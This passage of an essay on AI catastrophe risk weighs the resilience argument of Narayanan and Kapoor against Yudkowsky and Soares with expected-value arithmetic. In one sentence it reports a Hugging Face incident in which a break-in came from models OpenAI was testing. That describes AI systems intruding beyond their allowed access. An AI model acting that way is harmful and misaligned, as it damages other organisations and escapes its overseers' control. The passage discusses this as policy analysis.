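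Narayanan and Kapoor also consider estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe too speculative to justify drastic measures. This argument is only partly persuasive, because an unreliable estimate can also raise the average risk, as it did for the engineers who were 90% sure. But Narayanan and Kapoor can reply, much as Sunstein would, that nobody knows the risks of drastic restrictions either, and that resilience is useful whichever side is right.

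The Hugging Face incident supports both sides of this argument. Hugging Face showed resilience by detecting and stopping the intruders itself, which limited the damage. But the break-in came from models that OpenAI was testing, so slow adoption by the rest of the economy gave no protection.

In an expected-value calculation, resilience mostly reduces the size of the harm. If better defences cut the loss in the first example from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, the break-even probability would rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and isolating the system would be much harder to justify. Defences can't reduce the loss this way if the catastrophe leaves nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor think such catastrophes are too speculative to base policy on, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect one if anybody builds a superintelligence.
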